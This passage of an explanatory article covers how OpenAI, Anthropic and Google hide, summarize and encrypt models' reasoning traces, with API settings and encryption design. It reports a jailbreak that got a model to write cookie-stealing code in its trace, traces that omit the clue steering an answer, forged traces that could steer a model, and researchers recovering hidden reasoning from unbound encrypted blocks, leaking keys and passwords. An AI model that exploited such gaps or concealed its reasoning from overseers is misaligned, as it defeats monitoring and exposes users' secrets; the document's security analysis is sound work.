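# Summarized, Redacted and Encrypted Reasoning in Commercial AI Models

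## Reasoning traces and how providers came to hide them

A reasoning model is a language model that writes a long working text before it gives its answer. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, introduced its first one in September 2024, and Anthropic, Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek soon offered competing models. The working text often includes failed attempts, doubts and facts that the answer leaves out. Most customers of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can no longer read it. They pay for the full text, but depending on the provider and the settings, they get a summary written by a second model, a block of encrypted data, or only the answer.

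### What a raw trace is

A language model generates text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. OpenAI trained its first reasoning model, o1, with reinforcement learning, a method in which a model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever led to good results. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), reported large gains on hard problems. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model. Its accuracy kept rising as it spent more time reasoning.

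The full text that comes before the answer is the raw trace. Providers also call it the chain of thought, or thinking. Here is an invented example. A user has lost the key to a cable lock and asks how to get a bicycle free. The model might begin by writing:

> The user wants the lock off. A cable lock is thin, so bolt cutters would go through it in a few seconds. But I can't tell whose bicycle this is, and a thief would ask the same thing. I should suggest a locksmith, who will want proof of ownership. The shop may also be able to make a key from the number on the lock.

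The answer follows: "A locksmith can open the lock if you bring proof that the bicycle is yours. The shop that sold it may also be able to make you a new key."

Software developers reach such a model through an application programming interface, or API. Their program sends the provider a request containing the conversation so far and some settings, and the provider's servers return a response in labelled parts. In Anthropic's API, the trace or its substitute arrives in a part marked "thinking", and the answer in one marked "text". According to Anthropic's developer guide, *Thinking*, customers pay for the reasoning tokens (the tokens of the raw trace) at the output rate, even when the response does not include them.

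A raw trace is generated text, and it can leave out what led the model to its answer. Trace faithfulness is how accurately the trace reports what led to the answer. Anthropic measured this in the *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, the safety report released with the model in February 2025. Researchers asked the model multiple-choice questions with and without a clue that pointed to a particular option. When the clue moved the model to that option, the trace named the clue as the reason an average of 30% of the time on one set of questions and 19% on a harder one. Summary faithfulness, which is how accurately a summary reports the raw trace, is a separate property, because even a perfect summary will omit the clue if the trace does.

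### Harmful detail behind a safe answer

The bolt cutters in the example appear in the trace but not in the answer. Someone checking only the answer would find nothing wrong, but a user who can open the trace can still read the method. Bolt cutters are common knowledge, but a trace can reveal methods in the same way when the question is about malware or a weapon.

When Anthropic first displayed raw traces, it acknowledged in *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) that they might in rare cases include harmful material on subjects such as child safety, cyber attacks and dangerous weapons. It did not want to stop the model from writing such passages, since they could still help the model reach a harmless answer, so it chose to hide them from the user.

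In one example from the system card, a tester used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past a model's safety training, to ask for code that steals login cookies from visitors to a vulnerable website. In its trace, the model described the request as a legitimate educational topic, then wrote out the complete code before starting its answer. The card prints only the opening of the answer, so the example shows that a trace can be harmful, but not whether the answer was safe.

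It is hard to say how often a reasoning trace is harmful when the final answer is not. Anthropic found that traces broke its content policies less often than final answers did, and that answers were about as likely to break them with reasoning switched on as with it off, but it published no rates for either finding. Even a low overall rate for traces could include many cases in which only the trace was harmful.

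### Five things a customer may receive

The table applies each form to the bicycle question.

| What comes back | What the customer can read | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Raw trace | Every word, bolt cutters included | DeepSeek's API; Claude 3.7 Sonnet, except for flagged passages |
| Reasoning summary | A shorter text, such as "Considered how to open the lock, then chose to suggest a locksmith" | Gemini; Claude 4 and later models, on some of them only at the developer's request |
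| Redacted block | Nothing of the flagged passage, though earlier parts of the trace may stay readable | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Encrypted reasoning block | Nothing; the customer stores the data and sends it back | The "signature" field in Claude and Gemini |
| Omitted reasoning | The answer alone | Most Claude models of 2026, by default |

One response can combine several of these. Many requests are stateless, meaning that the provider keeps no record of earlier turns and the customer must resend them. The model needs its earlier reasoning to continue, so the provider sends the customer that reasoning in an encrypted block that only the provider can decrypt. Anthropic includes this block whether or not it also returns a summary. When a Claude response omits the reasoning, the text field is empty, but the signature field still contains the encrypted reasoning. Similarly, according to Google's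 *Gemini thinking*, every reasoning step comes with an encrypted signature, while the summary is optional and may be empty.

A redacted block looks much the same to the customer as other encrypted reasoning, but it appears because a safety system flagged something in that particular trace. Omission depends only on the model and the settings, regardless of what the trace is about.

The documentation conflicts on whether newer Claude models still produce redacted blocks. AWS, Amazon's cloud service, resells Claude, and its documentation page *Thinking encryption* says they do not. According to a comparison table in AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), the Claude 4 models put the whole trace, encrypted, in the signature field, which would leave little need for a separate block. But in November 2026 Anthropic's guide still told developers that the API might return redacted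 blocks, without naming the models. The guide is newer and more direct than the AWS pages, so it is safer for developers to write software that accepts redacted blocks.

### From o1 to omitted reasoning

OpenAI hid reasoning traces from the start. When it announced o1 on September 12, 2024, it published a few raw traces as samples and said users would otherwise see a model-written summary. Its reasons included monitoring, user experience and competitive advantage. Developers using the API saw less than that, and the programmer Simon Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, called it frustrating that customers paid for reasoning tokens they could not see.

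Unlike o1, the preview model from DeepSeek, a laboratory in Hangzhou, displayed its reasoning steps on the web. The news article *Reasoning Revealed* opened with this contrast. On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek (2025) released the finished model, DeepSeek-R1, under the MIT License, which lets anyone copy, change and sell it. The company also allowed customers to use the API's output for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs or reasoning of another, and published six smaller models distilled from R1.

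Anthropic also made its model's reasoning visible "in raw form" when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on February 24, 2025, except for potentially harmful content. A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, checked the trace as the model wrote it. If the classifier detected such content, the system encrypted that part and showed the user a notice that the rest of the thought process was not available. Anthropic called the visible trace a research preview and said it would reconsider whether to show reasoning in future models.

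It did so within three months, in the same week as Google. At the keynote of its I/O developer conference on May 20, Google (2025) announced summaries for two of its models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash. Google's *Gemini 2.5* explained that these organize the raw trace under headings, with key details and a note of any tools the model used. Three days later, *Gemini API I/O updates* (Basu Mallick, Kilpatrick and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that the summaries had also replaced the raw traces in AI Studio, Google's website for trying out its models. Developers protested on Google's forum. A reply in one of the threads, *Massive Regression*, explained that Google had removed raw traces from the API earlier and had left them in AI Studio for developers' benefit.

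Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on May 22, 2025. Its *Claude Platform* release notes for that date record a new default, which was to return a summary of the trace and encrypt the full trace in the signature field. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* says that a smaller model condensed long traces, but that at launch only about 5% of traces needed this and most of the others were short enough to display in full. Customers who wanted every raw trace could ask the sales team for access to a "Developer Mode".

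By late 2026 that latitude had gone from the standard service. Anthropic now states that the visible text is "never the raw chain of thought" and that no display setting returns it. The change came in stages:

- **February 19, 2026.** Anthropic retired Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the Claude model that had returned full traces. Requests to it now produce an error.
- **March 16, 2026.** Anthropic added a setting that lets developers leave the reasoning text out of a response. It presented this as a way to make answers start sooner, and the price stayed the same.
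- **April 2026.** Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview by invitation from April 7 and released Claude Opus 4.7 to all customers on April 16. These are the earliest models for which its guide gives omitted reasoning as the default.
- **June 9, 2026.** Claude Fable 5 arrived with the same default. Anthropic also introduced a new category of refusal, "reasoning_extraction", for requests that it blocks under its terms against reverse engineering or duplicating its models' outputs.

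The five models that Anthropic released in the autumn kept the default of omitting the reasoning text unless the developer asks for a summary. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* date the launch of Claude Opus 5.5 to September 22, Sonnet 5.5 to September 28, Haiku 5.5 to October 7, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 to November 9. Customers cannot switch off reasoning on Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2, so they pay for some text that they cannot view under any setting.

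Google's newer interface similarly returns only the final result unless the developer turns on summaries, according to *Gemini está pensando*, the Spanish version of Google's developer guide. Developers who use Claude or Gemini today without changing any settings will usually see no reasoning, whereas in early 2025 they could read Claude's nearly in full.

### Who still shows the raw trace

DeepSeek's API gives customers the chain of thought so that they can "view, display, and distill it", according to documentation current in April 2026. The trace arrives as ordinary text in a field beside the answer, and customers need no special access.

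DeepSeek would struggle to hide R1's trace in any case, because R1 is an open-weight model. Its weights, the numbers set in training that determine what the model writes, are free to download. Anyone with enough hardware can run the model on their own machines and see every token it generates. The same is true of any open-weight reasoning model. A company that hosts one for other people can still filter or summarize the trace before passing it on, but a customer who wants the original can switch hosts or run a copy.

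In August 2025, OpenAI also released two open-weight reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, whose raw traces any developer can read. It advised developers not to show those traces directly to the users of their applications, because the traces might contain hallucinated or harmful content, including language that does not meet OpenAI's safety policies. The provider of a hosted model decides how much of the reasoning users see, but developers who build applications with gpt-oss make that decision themselves, and OpenAI cannot enforce its advice.

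## How reasoning summaries are made and requested

The reasoning that customers can read from Claude, Gemini and GPT models today is usually a summary. Each provider has a setting that turns summaries on. A summarizer condenses the full reasoning trace for the customer, while the model answers from the trace itself.

### From raw trace to summary

In the earlier bicycle example, the model writes its raw trace on the provider's servers, including the bolt cutters, the worry about theft and the locksmith. The summarizer writes a shorter version of that trace, which the provider sends to the customer. The reasoning model writes its answer from the full trace and does not receive the shorter version.

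Anthropic states in its developer guide that "a different model" summarizes the reasoning and that the reasoning model does not receive the summary. A mistake in the summary therefore can't cause a mistake in the answer, but the summary can omit a mistake in the reasoning trace that affected the answer.

When a developer's program sends earlier reasoning back to Anthropic in a later turn, the server recovers the original from the encrypted signature. If the earlier response omitted the reasoning text, the server ignores anything the developer puts in the empty field, so developers can't steer the model by writing their own version of its reasoning there.

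Many applications stream their responses, meaning that the server sends each response in pieces as the model generates it. Google streams its summaries this way while the model is still generating. Anthropic reports that summarizing adds little delay, so its summaries can stream too. To keep up, a summarizer has to work through the trace in pieces, before the reasoning model has reached a conclusion. The start of a summary may therefore describe an approach the model later abandons.

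OpenAI's summaries also arrive in parts. Developers in *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, list separate signals for the start of a part, its text and its end. These signals alone don't show when the summarizing begins, because a summarizer that waits for the whole trace could also send them.

### OpenAI's summary settings

OpenAI returns a summary only if the request asks for one. The developer does this by giving the `summary` setting one of three values:

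- `auto` selects the most detailed summarizer available for the model. On most reasoning models it is equivalent to `detailed`.
- `detailed` works on o4-mini, a small reasoning model from 2025, among others.
- `concise` works on OpenAI's computer-use model, which operates a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. Support on other models is less clear.

The guide refers to a "concise summarizer", so the values may select different summarizers, or they may give one summarizer different instructions. OpenAI does not explain which, or how the two kinds of summary differ in length and content.

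Developers have been confused about which models support `concise`. In the forum thread *Unsupported value for Reasoning Summaries*, a developer posted an error message showing that the API rejected the value for o3 and accepted only `detailed`. OpenAI's API reference lists `concise` as supported for all reasoning models after GPT-5, but OpenAI's guide omits that rule. The guide's November 2026 version gives the same two examples, o4-mini and the computer-use model, as the June version, *Reasoning models*.

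A developer reported in *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27* that in late March 2026 GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini had begun to return empty summaries for `concise`, although they were supposed to support it. The `auto` and `detailed` values still worked. Another participant reproduced the fault on all three models and passed it to OpenAI. The developer, who had used `concise` on GPT-5.2 for several weeks, found that streamed responses took one or two seconds longer with the other values. For most purposes `auto` is still the safer choice, because it adjusts to what the model supports.

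OpenAI may also require customers to pass an identity check, called organization verification, before they can use summarizers with its latest reasoning models. It describes this as a safe deployment measure. A customer can therefore have access to a model but not to its summaries.

### Why OpenAI's summary can come back empty

OpenAI's API returns the summary as a list of text parts inside an item labelled "reasoning". The list can be empty, and the simplest reason is that the developer did not ask for a summary.

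Another possible reason for a missing summary is that the model did no reasoning. *Reasoning*, a documentation page for the UK AI Security Institute's model-testing software, warns that GPT-5.6 models may skip reasoning on prompts they treat as easy, even when the developer has requested high effort. Low effort might have a similar result. In *Does setting "reasoning.effort": "minimal" suppress reasoning summaries?*, a developer described getting no summary from GPT-5 at its `minimal` setting, but did not report whether the model had used any reasoning tokens.

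Sometimes the summary is missing even though the model has clearly reasoned. The thread about o3 opened in 2025 with such a case. The developer had requested a detailed summary, but the summary list was empty, even though 512 of the response's 560 output tokens were reasoning tokens. OpenAI's staff first attributed the problem to the model's behavior, especially in long conversations and when the model called a tool before giving its final text. (A tool is an outside function, such as a web search, that the model can ask the developer's program to run.) They later announced that OpenAI had reversed the change responsible.

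Developers continued to report empty summaries. A staff member later replied in the same thread that the omissions were "known and expected" under certain conditions, particularly when the request included tools. The staff member recommended leaving the tools setting out of the request, since even an empty list could make summaries less reliable. By then, OpenAI had introduced an improved summary process for GPT-5 models and planned to extend it to o3. But a developer who asked about GPT-5.2 was still told to expect occasional empty summaries.

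That workaround is useless for an agent, which is a program that completes a task through a series of tool calls. The summaries are therefore least reliable in work where a developer may most want to know why the model took an action. The explanation comes from forum replies, and the guide's section on summaries does not mention that a requested summary may be missing.

Developers can at least tell whether the model reasoned, because the API returns the number of reasoning tokens, which is zero if the model answered without reasoning. In the `concise` case, the developer asked GPT-5.2 to count the letter "h" in the English spelling of a product. The summary was empty, but the response listed 302 reasoning tokens.

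### Anthropic's display setting

Anthropic controls summaries with a setting called `display`. The value `summarized` returns a summary, and `omitted` returns a thinking block with no readable text.

By default, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models return a summary, while Claude Opus 4.7 and all later models omit it. Anthropic's list of defaults confirms reports that the change came with Opus 4.7, although the slightly older Claude Mythos Preview also omits summaries by default. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking* said that developers could pass `summarized` to get summaries where the default was `omitted`.

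Willison (2026), an outside developer, announced support for Opus 4.7 in *llm-anthropic 0.25* on the day the model was released, along with a new option for displaying its reasoning.

A developer who moves from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 and changes only the model's name will lose the summary without getting an error. Reasoning is off by default on Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8. To see a summary from Opus 4.7, a developer must turn reasoning on and set `display` to `summarized`. On Claude 5 and later models, reasoning is on by default, so the developer only needs to set `display`.

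According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, the newest models determine when and how much to reason. The guide tells developers to send back every thinking block unchanged, including empty ones, which still carry the encrypted reasoning.

When a Claude model skips reasoning on a simple request, the response contains no thinking block, whatever the `display` setting. An empty block under `omitted` usually means Anthropic has withheld some reasoning. An empty list from OpenAI is more ambiguous because it may result from a failed summary.

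Claude's summaries also differ by model. On Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models, the first few lines are more detailed than the rest. Anthropic says this helps with prompt engineering, or refining the instructions given to a model. Those lines may show a developer how the model interpreted the request. Mythos Preview has no such opening because its trace is summarized from the first token.

#### Progress updates

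Some recent Claude models also write progress updates between tool calls, which are short notes for the person watching an agent on what the model has found and will do next. In one of Anthropic's examples, a model repairing a login test writes, "Confirmed the retry path never refreshes the expired token." Anthropic is testing a third value of `display`, `updates`, that shows these notes and hides everything else.

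The customer receives a summary of each note, normally a sentence or two. If the developer's program sends the block back, the model gets the full note. Under `summarized`, summaries of the notes and summaries of the reasoning arrive in the same kind of block, and nothing in the response distinguishes them. Some of the text that appears as Claude's thinking therefore summarizes something the model wrote for an audience, and a developer trying to find out how the model reached a decision could easily mistake it for evidence of the model's private reasoning.

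#### Access to the full reasoning

In May 2026, Anthropic's *使用擴展思考進行構建*, the Chinese edition of its extended thinking guide, still directed customers to the sales team in the "rare cases" when they needed the raw trace from Claude 4 models. The November 2026 guide does not mention this route, so it is unclear whether Anthropic still makes private arrangements. Ordinary developers have no documented way to get the raw trace.

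Asking a model to repeat its reasoning in its answer is not a reliable way to see that reasoning. Anthropic warns that such a request may end in a refusal on six recent models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. It tells developers to read the thinking blocks instead, which contain at most a summary.

### Google's thought summaries

Google calls its version thought summaries. In the Interactions API, its newer interface for Gemini, developers turn them on by setting `thinking_summaries` to `auto`, or turn them off explicitly with `none`. As of May 2026, Google's guide lists no setting for the length of the summaries.

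Each stage of reasoning arrives as a "thought" step. Unlike OpenAI, Google lists in its guide the reasons why a step's summary may be empty:

- The request was simple, and the model did not reason enough to generate a summary.
- The developer had turned summaries off.
- The reasoning was in a form, such as an image, that may have no text summary.

The third reason applies because Gemini's reasoning can include images as well as text, and so can its summaries. Google tells developers to write code that can handle an empty or absent summary in any thought step.

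Google recommends analyzing thought summaries to understand failures and improve prompts. This helps only if the summary includes whatever went wrong. If the model misread a date early in its trace and the summary left out that step, a developer might rewrite a part of the prompt that hadn't caused the error.

### The same request to three providers

Suppose a developer asks each provider's model for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, the largest number that divides both exactly, and requests a summary of its reasoning. The answer is 21. Anthropic's guide uses this question as an example.

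Claude's response contains two blocks. The first, of type "thinking", has a `thinking` field that contains the summary and a `signature` field that contains the encrypted reasoning. In Anthropic's example, the summary names the Euclidean algorithm, a method of repeated division, and then gives three lines of arithmetic ending in 21. The second block, of type "text", contains the answer. If the developer had left `display` at its default on a current model, the same two blocks would arrive, but the `thinking` field would be empty.

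OpenAI's response also has two main parts, a "reasoning" item followed by a "message" item that contains the answer. The reasoning item contains the `summary` list, in which each entry has its own text. In a stateless request, it also includes encrypted reasoning. OpenAI's guide illustrates this format with the question "What is the capital of France?" The summary has a bold heading, "Answering a simple question", and four sentences, partly about whether to add some of the city's charm to the reply. The answer is one sentence. A summary for the arithmetic question would also have a heading and a short account of the method.

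Google's response is a series of steps, with the summary and signature in a "thought" step and the answer in a "model_output" step. In Google's example, a logic puzzle about which of three people lives in which house, the summary begins with the heading "Evaluating the clues". The response lists 62 tokens of input, 297 of reasoning and 171 of answer, so the customer could not read the largest part of the exchange.

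| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting that requests a summary | `summary`: `auto`, `concise` or `detailed` | `display`: `summarized` | `thinking_summaries`: `auto` |
| Result if the developer leaves it out | No summary | No summary on Opus 4.7 and later; a summary on older models | No summary |
| Location of the summary | `summary` list in the "reasoning" item | `thinking` field in the "thinking" block | `summary` list in the "thought" step |
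| Location of the answer | "message" item | "text" block | "model_output" step |
| Count of reasoning tokens | `reasoning_tokens` | `thinking_tokens` | `total_thought_tokens` |

A field's name does not always show whether it holds a summary or a raw trace. OpenAI and Google put summaries in a field called `summary`, but Anthropic puts them in `thinking`, the field it also used for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's raw traces. Someone reading stored Anthropic responses from both periods would need to know which model wrote each one to tell a trace from a summary.

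All three providers report how many tokens the model used for reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, Anthropic's count covers the internal reasoning, not the summary. A large count beside a two-line summary means that the summarizer left out most of the text, but the count does not show whether the missing text mattered.

### What providers do not disclose

None of the three providers names its summarizer in its developer guide. Anthropic says only that it is a different model from the one the customer chose. OpenAI refers to "summarizers" and their levels of detail. Google's guide says that thinking models generate full thoughts and then output summaries, but it doesn't mention a separate summarizer. Customers can't look up how capable the summarizer is or test it on their own text.

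The guides also give no version numbers for summarizers. OpenAI staff mentioned the improved process for GPT-5 while answering complaints on the forum. If summaries of a model's reasoning become vaguer, a developer can't directly tell whether the model or the summarizer has changed.

The summarizers' instructions are also unpublished. kb.iter.ca's *Extracting claude.ai CoT summarizer prompt* (2026) presents what its author believes are the instructions for one summarizer in the Claude app. They specify a summary of the assistant's thoughts in fewer than ten words, shown to the user once the thinking is finished. This copy is unconfirmed, and language models can invent instructions when asked to reveal their own. It also covers only the app's short label, so it is poor evidence of how Anthropic produces the longer summaries in its API.

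The summarizer's instructions would help explain what a summary leaves out. Anthropic says that summarizing prevents misuse, but its guide does not specify whether the summarizer is instructed to remove dangerous details, or which ones. If a summary omits a detail such as bolt cutters, the summarizer may have removed it as a hazard or dropped it to save space.

Anthropic also says its summaries preserve the "key ideas" of the reasoning, but gives no measurement to support this. The guides from OpenAI and Google contain no error rates either. Customers therefore can't learn from the documentation how often a summary leaves out an important step or includes one the model never took.

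## Encrypted reasoning passed between requests

When a task takes several requests, the model needs its raw trace again, including whatever the summarizer left out. Providers that hide the trace usually return it in encrypted form, and the customer's program sends it back with the next request.

### Why the reasoning has to survive

A language model retains nothing between requests, so the server supplies the conversation so far each time. This causes little trouble in ordinary chat, because the earlier answers usually contain what the model needs. But when an agent calls a tool, the model stops partway through its response, the developer's program runs the tool, and a new request returns the result. Without the reasoning trace, the model has a record of which tool it called but not why. Google Cloud's developer guide *Thought signatures* compares the encrypted trace to a "save state" from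 which the model resumes.

OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* (2025) reports that, with the same prompt and setup, returning the earlier reasoning improved results by about 3% on SWE-bench, a test in which models fix bugs in real software.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a bug that made Claude Code, the company's coding agent, lose its earlier reasoning. A change on March 26, 2026, was meant to discard old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of the bug, the program also discarded reasoning on every later turn. If the user sent a message during a tool call, it discarded even the reasoning behind that call. The agent kept working, but with less and less of the reasoning behind its earlier choices. Users complained of forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices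 until Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10. Two other changes that spring also made Claude Code worse, so the complaints don't measure the effect of the lost reasoning alone.

Providers differ on how long they retain a model's reasoning after a turn ends. As of May 2025, OpenAI's API discarded it, because OpenAI had trained its models to work without it outside tool calls. Anthropic now keeps the reasoning from all earlier turns by default on Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and later models. It bills the retained reasoning as input, so customers pay for text they can't read, first when the model writes it and again each time a later request includes it.

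### Who stores the trace

OpenAI's Responses API, its main interface for reasoning models, can keep the reasoning trace on OpenAI's servers. The response includes an identifier, which the developer includes in the next request. For a stateless request, the developer sets `store` to false and asks for `reasoning.encrypted_content`. OpenAI then returns the trace as an encrypted block, which the developer sends back with the next request.

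Some organizations need the stateless method because their policies or legal obligations forbid the provider to retain their data. OpenAI calls this zero data retention and automatically switches storage off for these customers. When an encrypted block arrives, the server decrypts it in memory, uses it for the next response and discards it without writing it to disk. The server also encrypts any new reasoning and returns it with the response. OpenAI can still see the readable text while the model is running, because zero data retention only limits what it keeps.

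One such customer asked on OpenAI's forum whether the program also had to return the reasoning summary. Someone replied in the thread, *Does the responses API need reasoning summary from previous calls?*, that the model reads the encrypted reasoning, not the summary. They recommended returning everything as received, since removing the summaries would save no tokens.

Customers of Anthropic's API normally have to resend the whole conversation, including encrypted blocks, with each request. On November 2, 2026, Anthropic began testing an alternative called message threads, in which the server keeps the conversation and the customer sends only new messages. A thread expires five minutes after its last request, so it suits an agent that works continuously but not a project that someone resumes the next day.

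A provider that returns reasoning in encrypted blocks may still retain data. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 both return their reasoning this way, and Anthropic requires 30-day data retention for both. Customers who forbid retention can't use either model unless Anthropic expressly authorizes it.

### One tool call in order

Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows* gives a complete example, in which a user asks about the weather in Paris.

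1. The developer's program sends the question, along with a description of a tool called `get_weather` that takes the name of a city.
2. The model reasons, decides to call the tool and stops. The response contains a thinking block, whose `signature` field holds the encrypted trace, and a tool request with the input "Paris" and an identifier.
3. The program looks up the weather and gets 88°F. The model is not running during this step.
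4. The program sends a second request. It contains the original question, both blocks exactly as they arrived, and the weather result labelled with the identifier.
5. The server verifies and decrypts the signature and puts the reasoning back in front of the model. The model then finishes its answer, giving the temperature as 88°F (31°C). It may reason again first, which produces another encrypted block.

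The program does not need a key, because it only copies the block from one message to the next. Anthropic treats the whole exchange as a single turn, even though it takes two requests.

Encrypted blocks accumulate over longer tasks. In an example from Google's *Thought Signatures*, a user asks Gemini to check a flight and, if it is late, to book a taxi for two hours before departure. Gemini's request to check the flight includes a signature. The program reports that the flight is delayed until noon, and Gemini requests a taxi for 10 a.m., with a second signature. When the program confirms the booking, it must send back both signatures.

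### Each provider's field and rules

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field | `encrypted_content` | `signature` | `thoughtSignature` |
| Location | The "reasoning" item | The "thinking" block | The function call, or the last part of a response without one |
| When the provider sends it | When a developer asks for it | With every thinking block | With every Gemini 3 function call, except that parallel calls share one |
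| When the customer must return it | During a turn with tool calls, unless OpenAI stores the reasoning | During a turn with tool calls | During a turn with function calls, on Gemini 3 |

The Google column describes its older interface. In the newer one, as the previous section explained, the signature arrives in a separate "thought" step.

Gemini 3 rejects a request that is missing a required signature. It returns error 400, the standard code for a faulty request, with a message such as "Function call FC1 in the 1. content block is missing a thought_signature." Signatures are required even when the developer has set reasoning to its minimal level. The server checks the first function call in every step after the user's most recent ordinary message, but does not check earlier turns.

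Gemini can also make several calls at once, for example to get the weather in Paris and London. In that case, only the first call has a signature, and the program must send back both calls, followed by both results. If it alternates calls and results, the server returns the same error code. Leaving out the signature on a plain text response causes no error, but Google warns that performance may suffer.

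Conversations that developers import from another company's model have no Gemini signatures. For these cases Google publishes a placeholder value that skips the check, though Google Cloud warns that using it harms performance. Since any developer can use the placeholder, the check mainly prevents accidental loss of reasoning. Google's official software libraries return signatures automatically, so the error mostly affects developers who build or trim the conversation history themselves.

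Anthropic also bars developers from editing, reordering or partly removing a run of thinking blocks in the latest response. Outside tool use, developers may leave out reasoning from earlier turns, but not a block between two others that they return. They must also return redacted blocks, which a program will drop if it looks only for blocks labelled "thinking".

### Confidentiality, integrity and binding

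A secure encrypted block needs three properties:

- **Confidentiality:** outsiders, including the customer, cannot read the block.
- **Integrity:** nobody can alter the block without the provider detecting it.
- **Binding to context:** the block works only for the user, conversation and model that produced it.

As of July 2026, none of the three providers had published a detailed description of its encryption. Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, describe the blocks as a standard construction called authenticated encryption with associated data. It takes a secret key, the text to hide, a value used only once (a nonce) and some associated data that need not be secret. It produces the encrypted text and a short authentication tag:

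> (encrypted text, tag) = Encrypt(key, nonce, associated data, raw trace)

When a block comes back, the server uses the key to check the tag against the encrypted text and the associated data. If either has changed, the check fails and the server can reject the block. The tag therefore provides integrity in addition to the confidentiality provided by encryption. The provider can also bind a block to particular information, such as the customer's account, by including it in the associated data. The check then fails if a different account sends the block. Without the account in the associated data, a genuine block passes regardless of who sends it.

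#### Reading and altering blocks

The cryptographer Matthew Green examined the blocks in May 2026 and reported that none of their fields seemed readable or open to useful alteration (Green, 2026, *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*). One expert's failed attempts don't prove that a design is secure, but they are better evidence than the providers' own brief descriptions.

According to Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking*, the API returns an "invalid signature" error if a thinking block's signature is incomplete, altered or empty. This check protects the model as well as the provider's secrets. Without it, a customer could write a false trace in which the model had already decided to carry out a harmful request, and the model would continue from it.

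An authentication tag on each block does not by itself show whether blocks have been reordered or removed. It also cannot show that a genuine block has been placed in the wrong conversation, so binding each block to its conversation is a separate requirement.

#### The missing binding

In May, Green told the providers that encrypted reasoning blocks could work outside their original context. By Green's account, the providers did not acknowledge any security implications. In August 2026, Panfilov and colleagues disclosed that they had been able to recover hidden reasoning from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models because the blocks were not bound to their original context. They said the providers had then blocked the method.

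Providers had practical reasons to make blocks portable. Portable blocks preserve the reasoning when a customer switches to a cheaper model halfway through a task, moves to another cloud platform, or shortens a conversation that has grown too long.

Anthropic has since published detailed binding rules, which it explains in a developer guide and a help article, both titled *Preserved thinking*.

| Binding | Condition | If the condition fails | Where it applies |
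|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | The developer's standing instructions, the tools and all earlier messages are unchanged | An error, or the API drops the block if the developer has chosen that | Every account on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2; accounts created since August 31, 2026 on Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 |
| Model | The receiving model is one that can read the block | The API drops the block without an error | All current models, each with its own list |
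| Account | The sender is the account that produced the block, or one linked to it | The API drops the block without an error | Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 |

Anthropic says the conversation rule is mainly meant to prevent distillation. It started with new accounts because it saw the most distillation-related abuse there. It says the account rule also protects privacy by keeping a shared or leaked transcript from exposing the reasoning inside it.

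A model can sometimes read encrypted reasoning that a different model produced. On Anthropic's own API, Fable 5.2 can read blocks from Opus 5.5, so a conversation that moves from Opus to Fable keeps its reasoning. Opus 5.5 can't read blocks from Fable 5.2, so a conversation that moves the other way continues without Fable's reasoning. The API leaves the unreadable blocks in the customer's copy, and the reasoning becomes available again if the conversation returns to Fable.

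Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 therefore come closest to meeting all three requirements. Anthropic does not restrict older models' blocks to one account, so their protection is weaker. For OpenAI and Google, Panfilov and colleagues report only that they could no longer repeat their attacks, which does not show how closely either company now binds its blocks.

### Sensitive data in public logs

Developers often publish the logs of their agents' work so that others can check or reproduce it. A full log includes the encrypted blocks. Before the providers' fix, Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 public logs from Claude, GPT and Gemini models on GitHub and Hugging Face. They recovered the text of 315,320 encrypted blocks and used a language model to flag private information in it.

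Researchers found sensitive items in the encrypted blocks of 328 logs, or 4.9%. Only 1,028 blocks, about 0.3%, contained any. The percentage is higher for logs because a log contains many blocks, and one is enough to expose a password.

Many of the logs came from benchmarks, standard tests that sometimes give the agent an invented person's details, so the researchers counted items from real user sessions separately. Those items included 62 API keys (codes that give a program access to a paid or private service), 33 passwords, 24 access tokens, 7 private keys and 30 personal email addresses.

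Of the 704 items from genuine sessions, 640 also appeared in the visible conversation, where anyone could read them, so encryption did not create the problem for most of these developers. A developer could have found those 640 by searching the log. Even a careful search would have missed the other 64, which appeared nowhere in the visible conversation. Some may have come from a memory feature that supplies the model with information from earlier sessions. Others may have stayed in the encrypted blocks after the developer removed them from the visible text.

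Asking an agent to remove private information can add copies of it to the log, because the model rereads the conversation and may list the items in its hidden reasoning. In one of the logs, a developer asked an OpenAI coding model to prepare a project for publication on GitHub, and the model restated the API keys it had to remove in its encrypted reasoning. The log could then still contain the keys even if the visible files did not.

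These figures are estimates. The researchers could not compare the recovered text with the providers' originals, and they used a language model to make the judgments about privacy. They also searched only some of the public logs. They expect private logs to contain more sensitive data, since people are more careful about what they publish, but they did not test any private logs.

#### Why users can't clean the blocks

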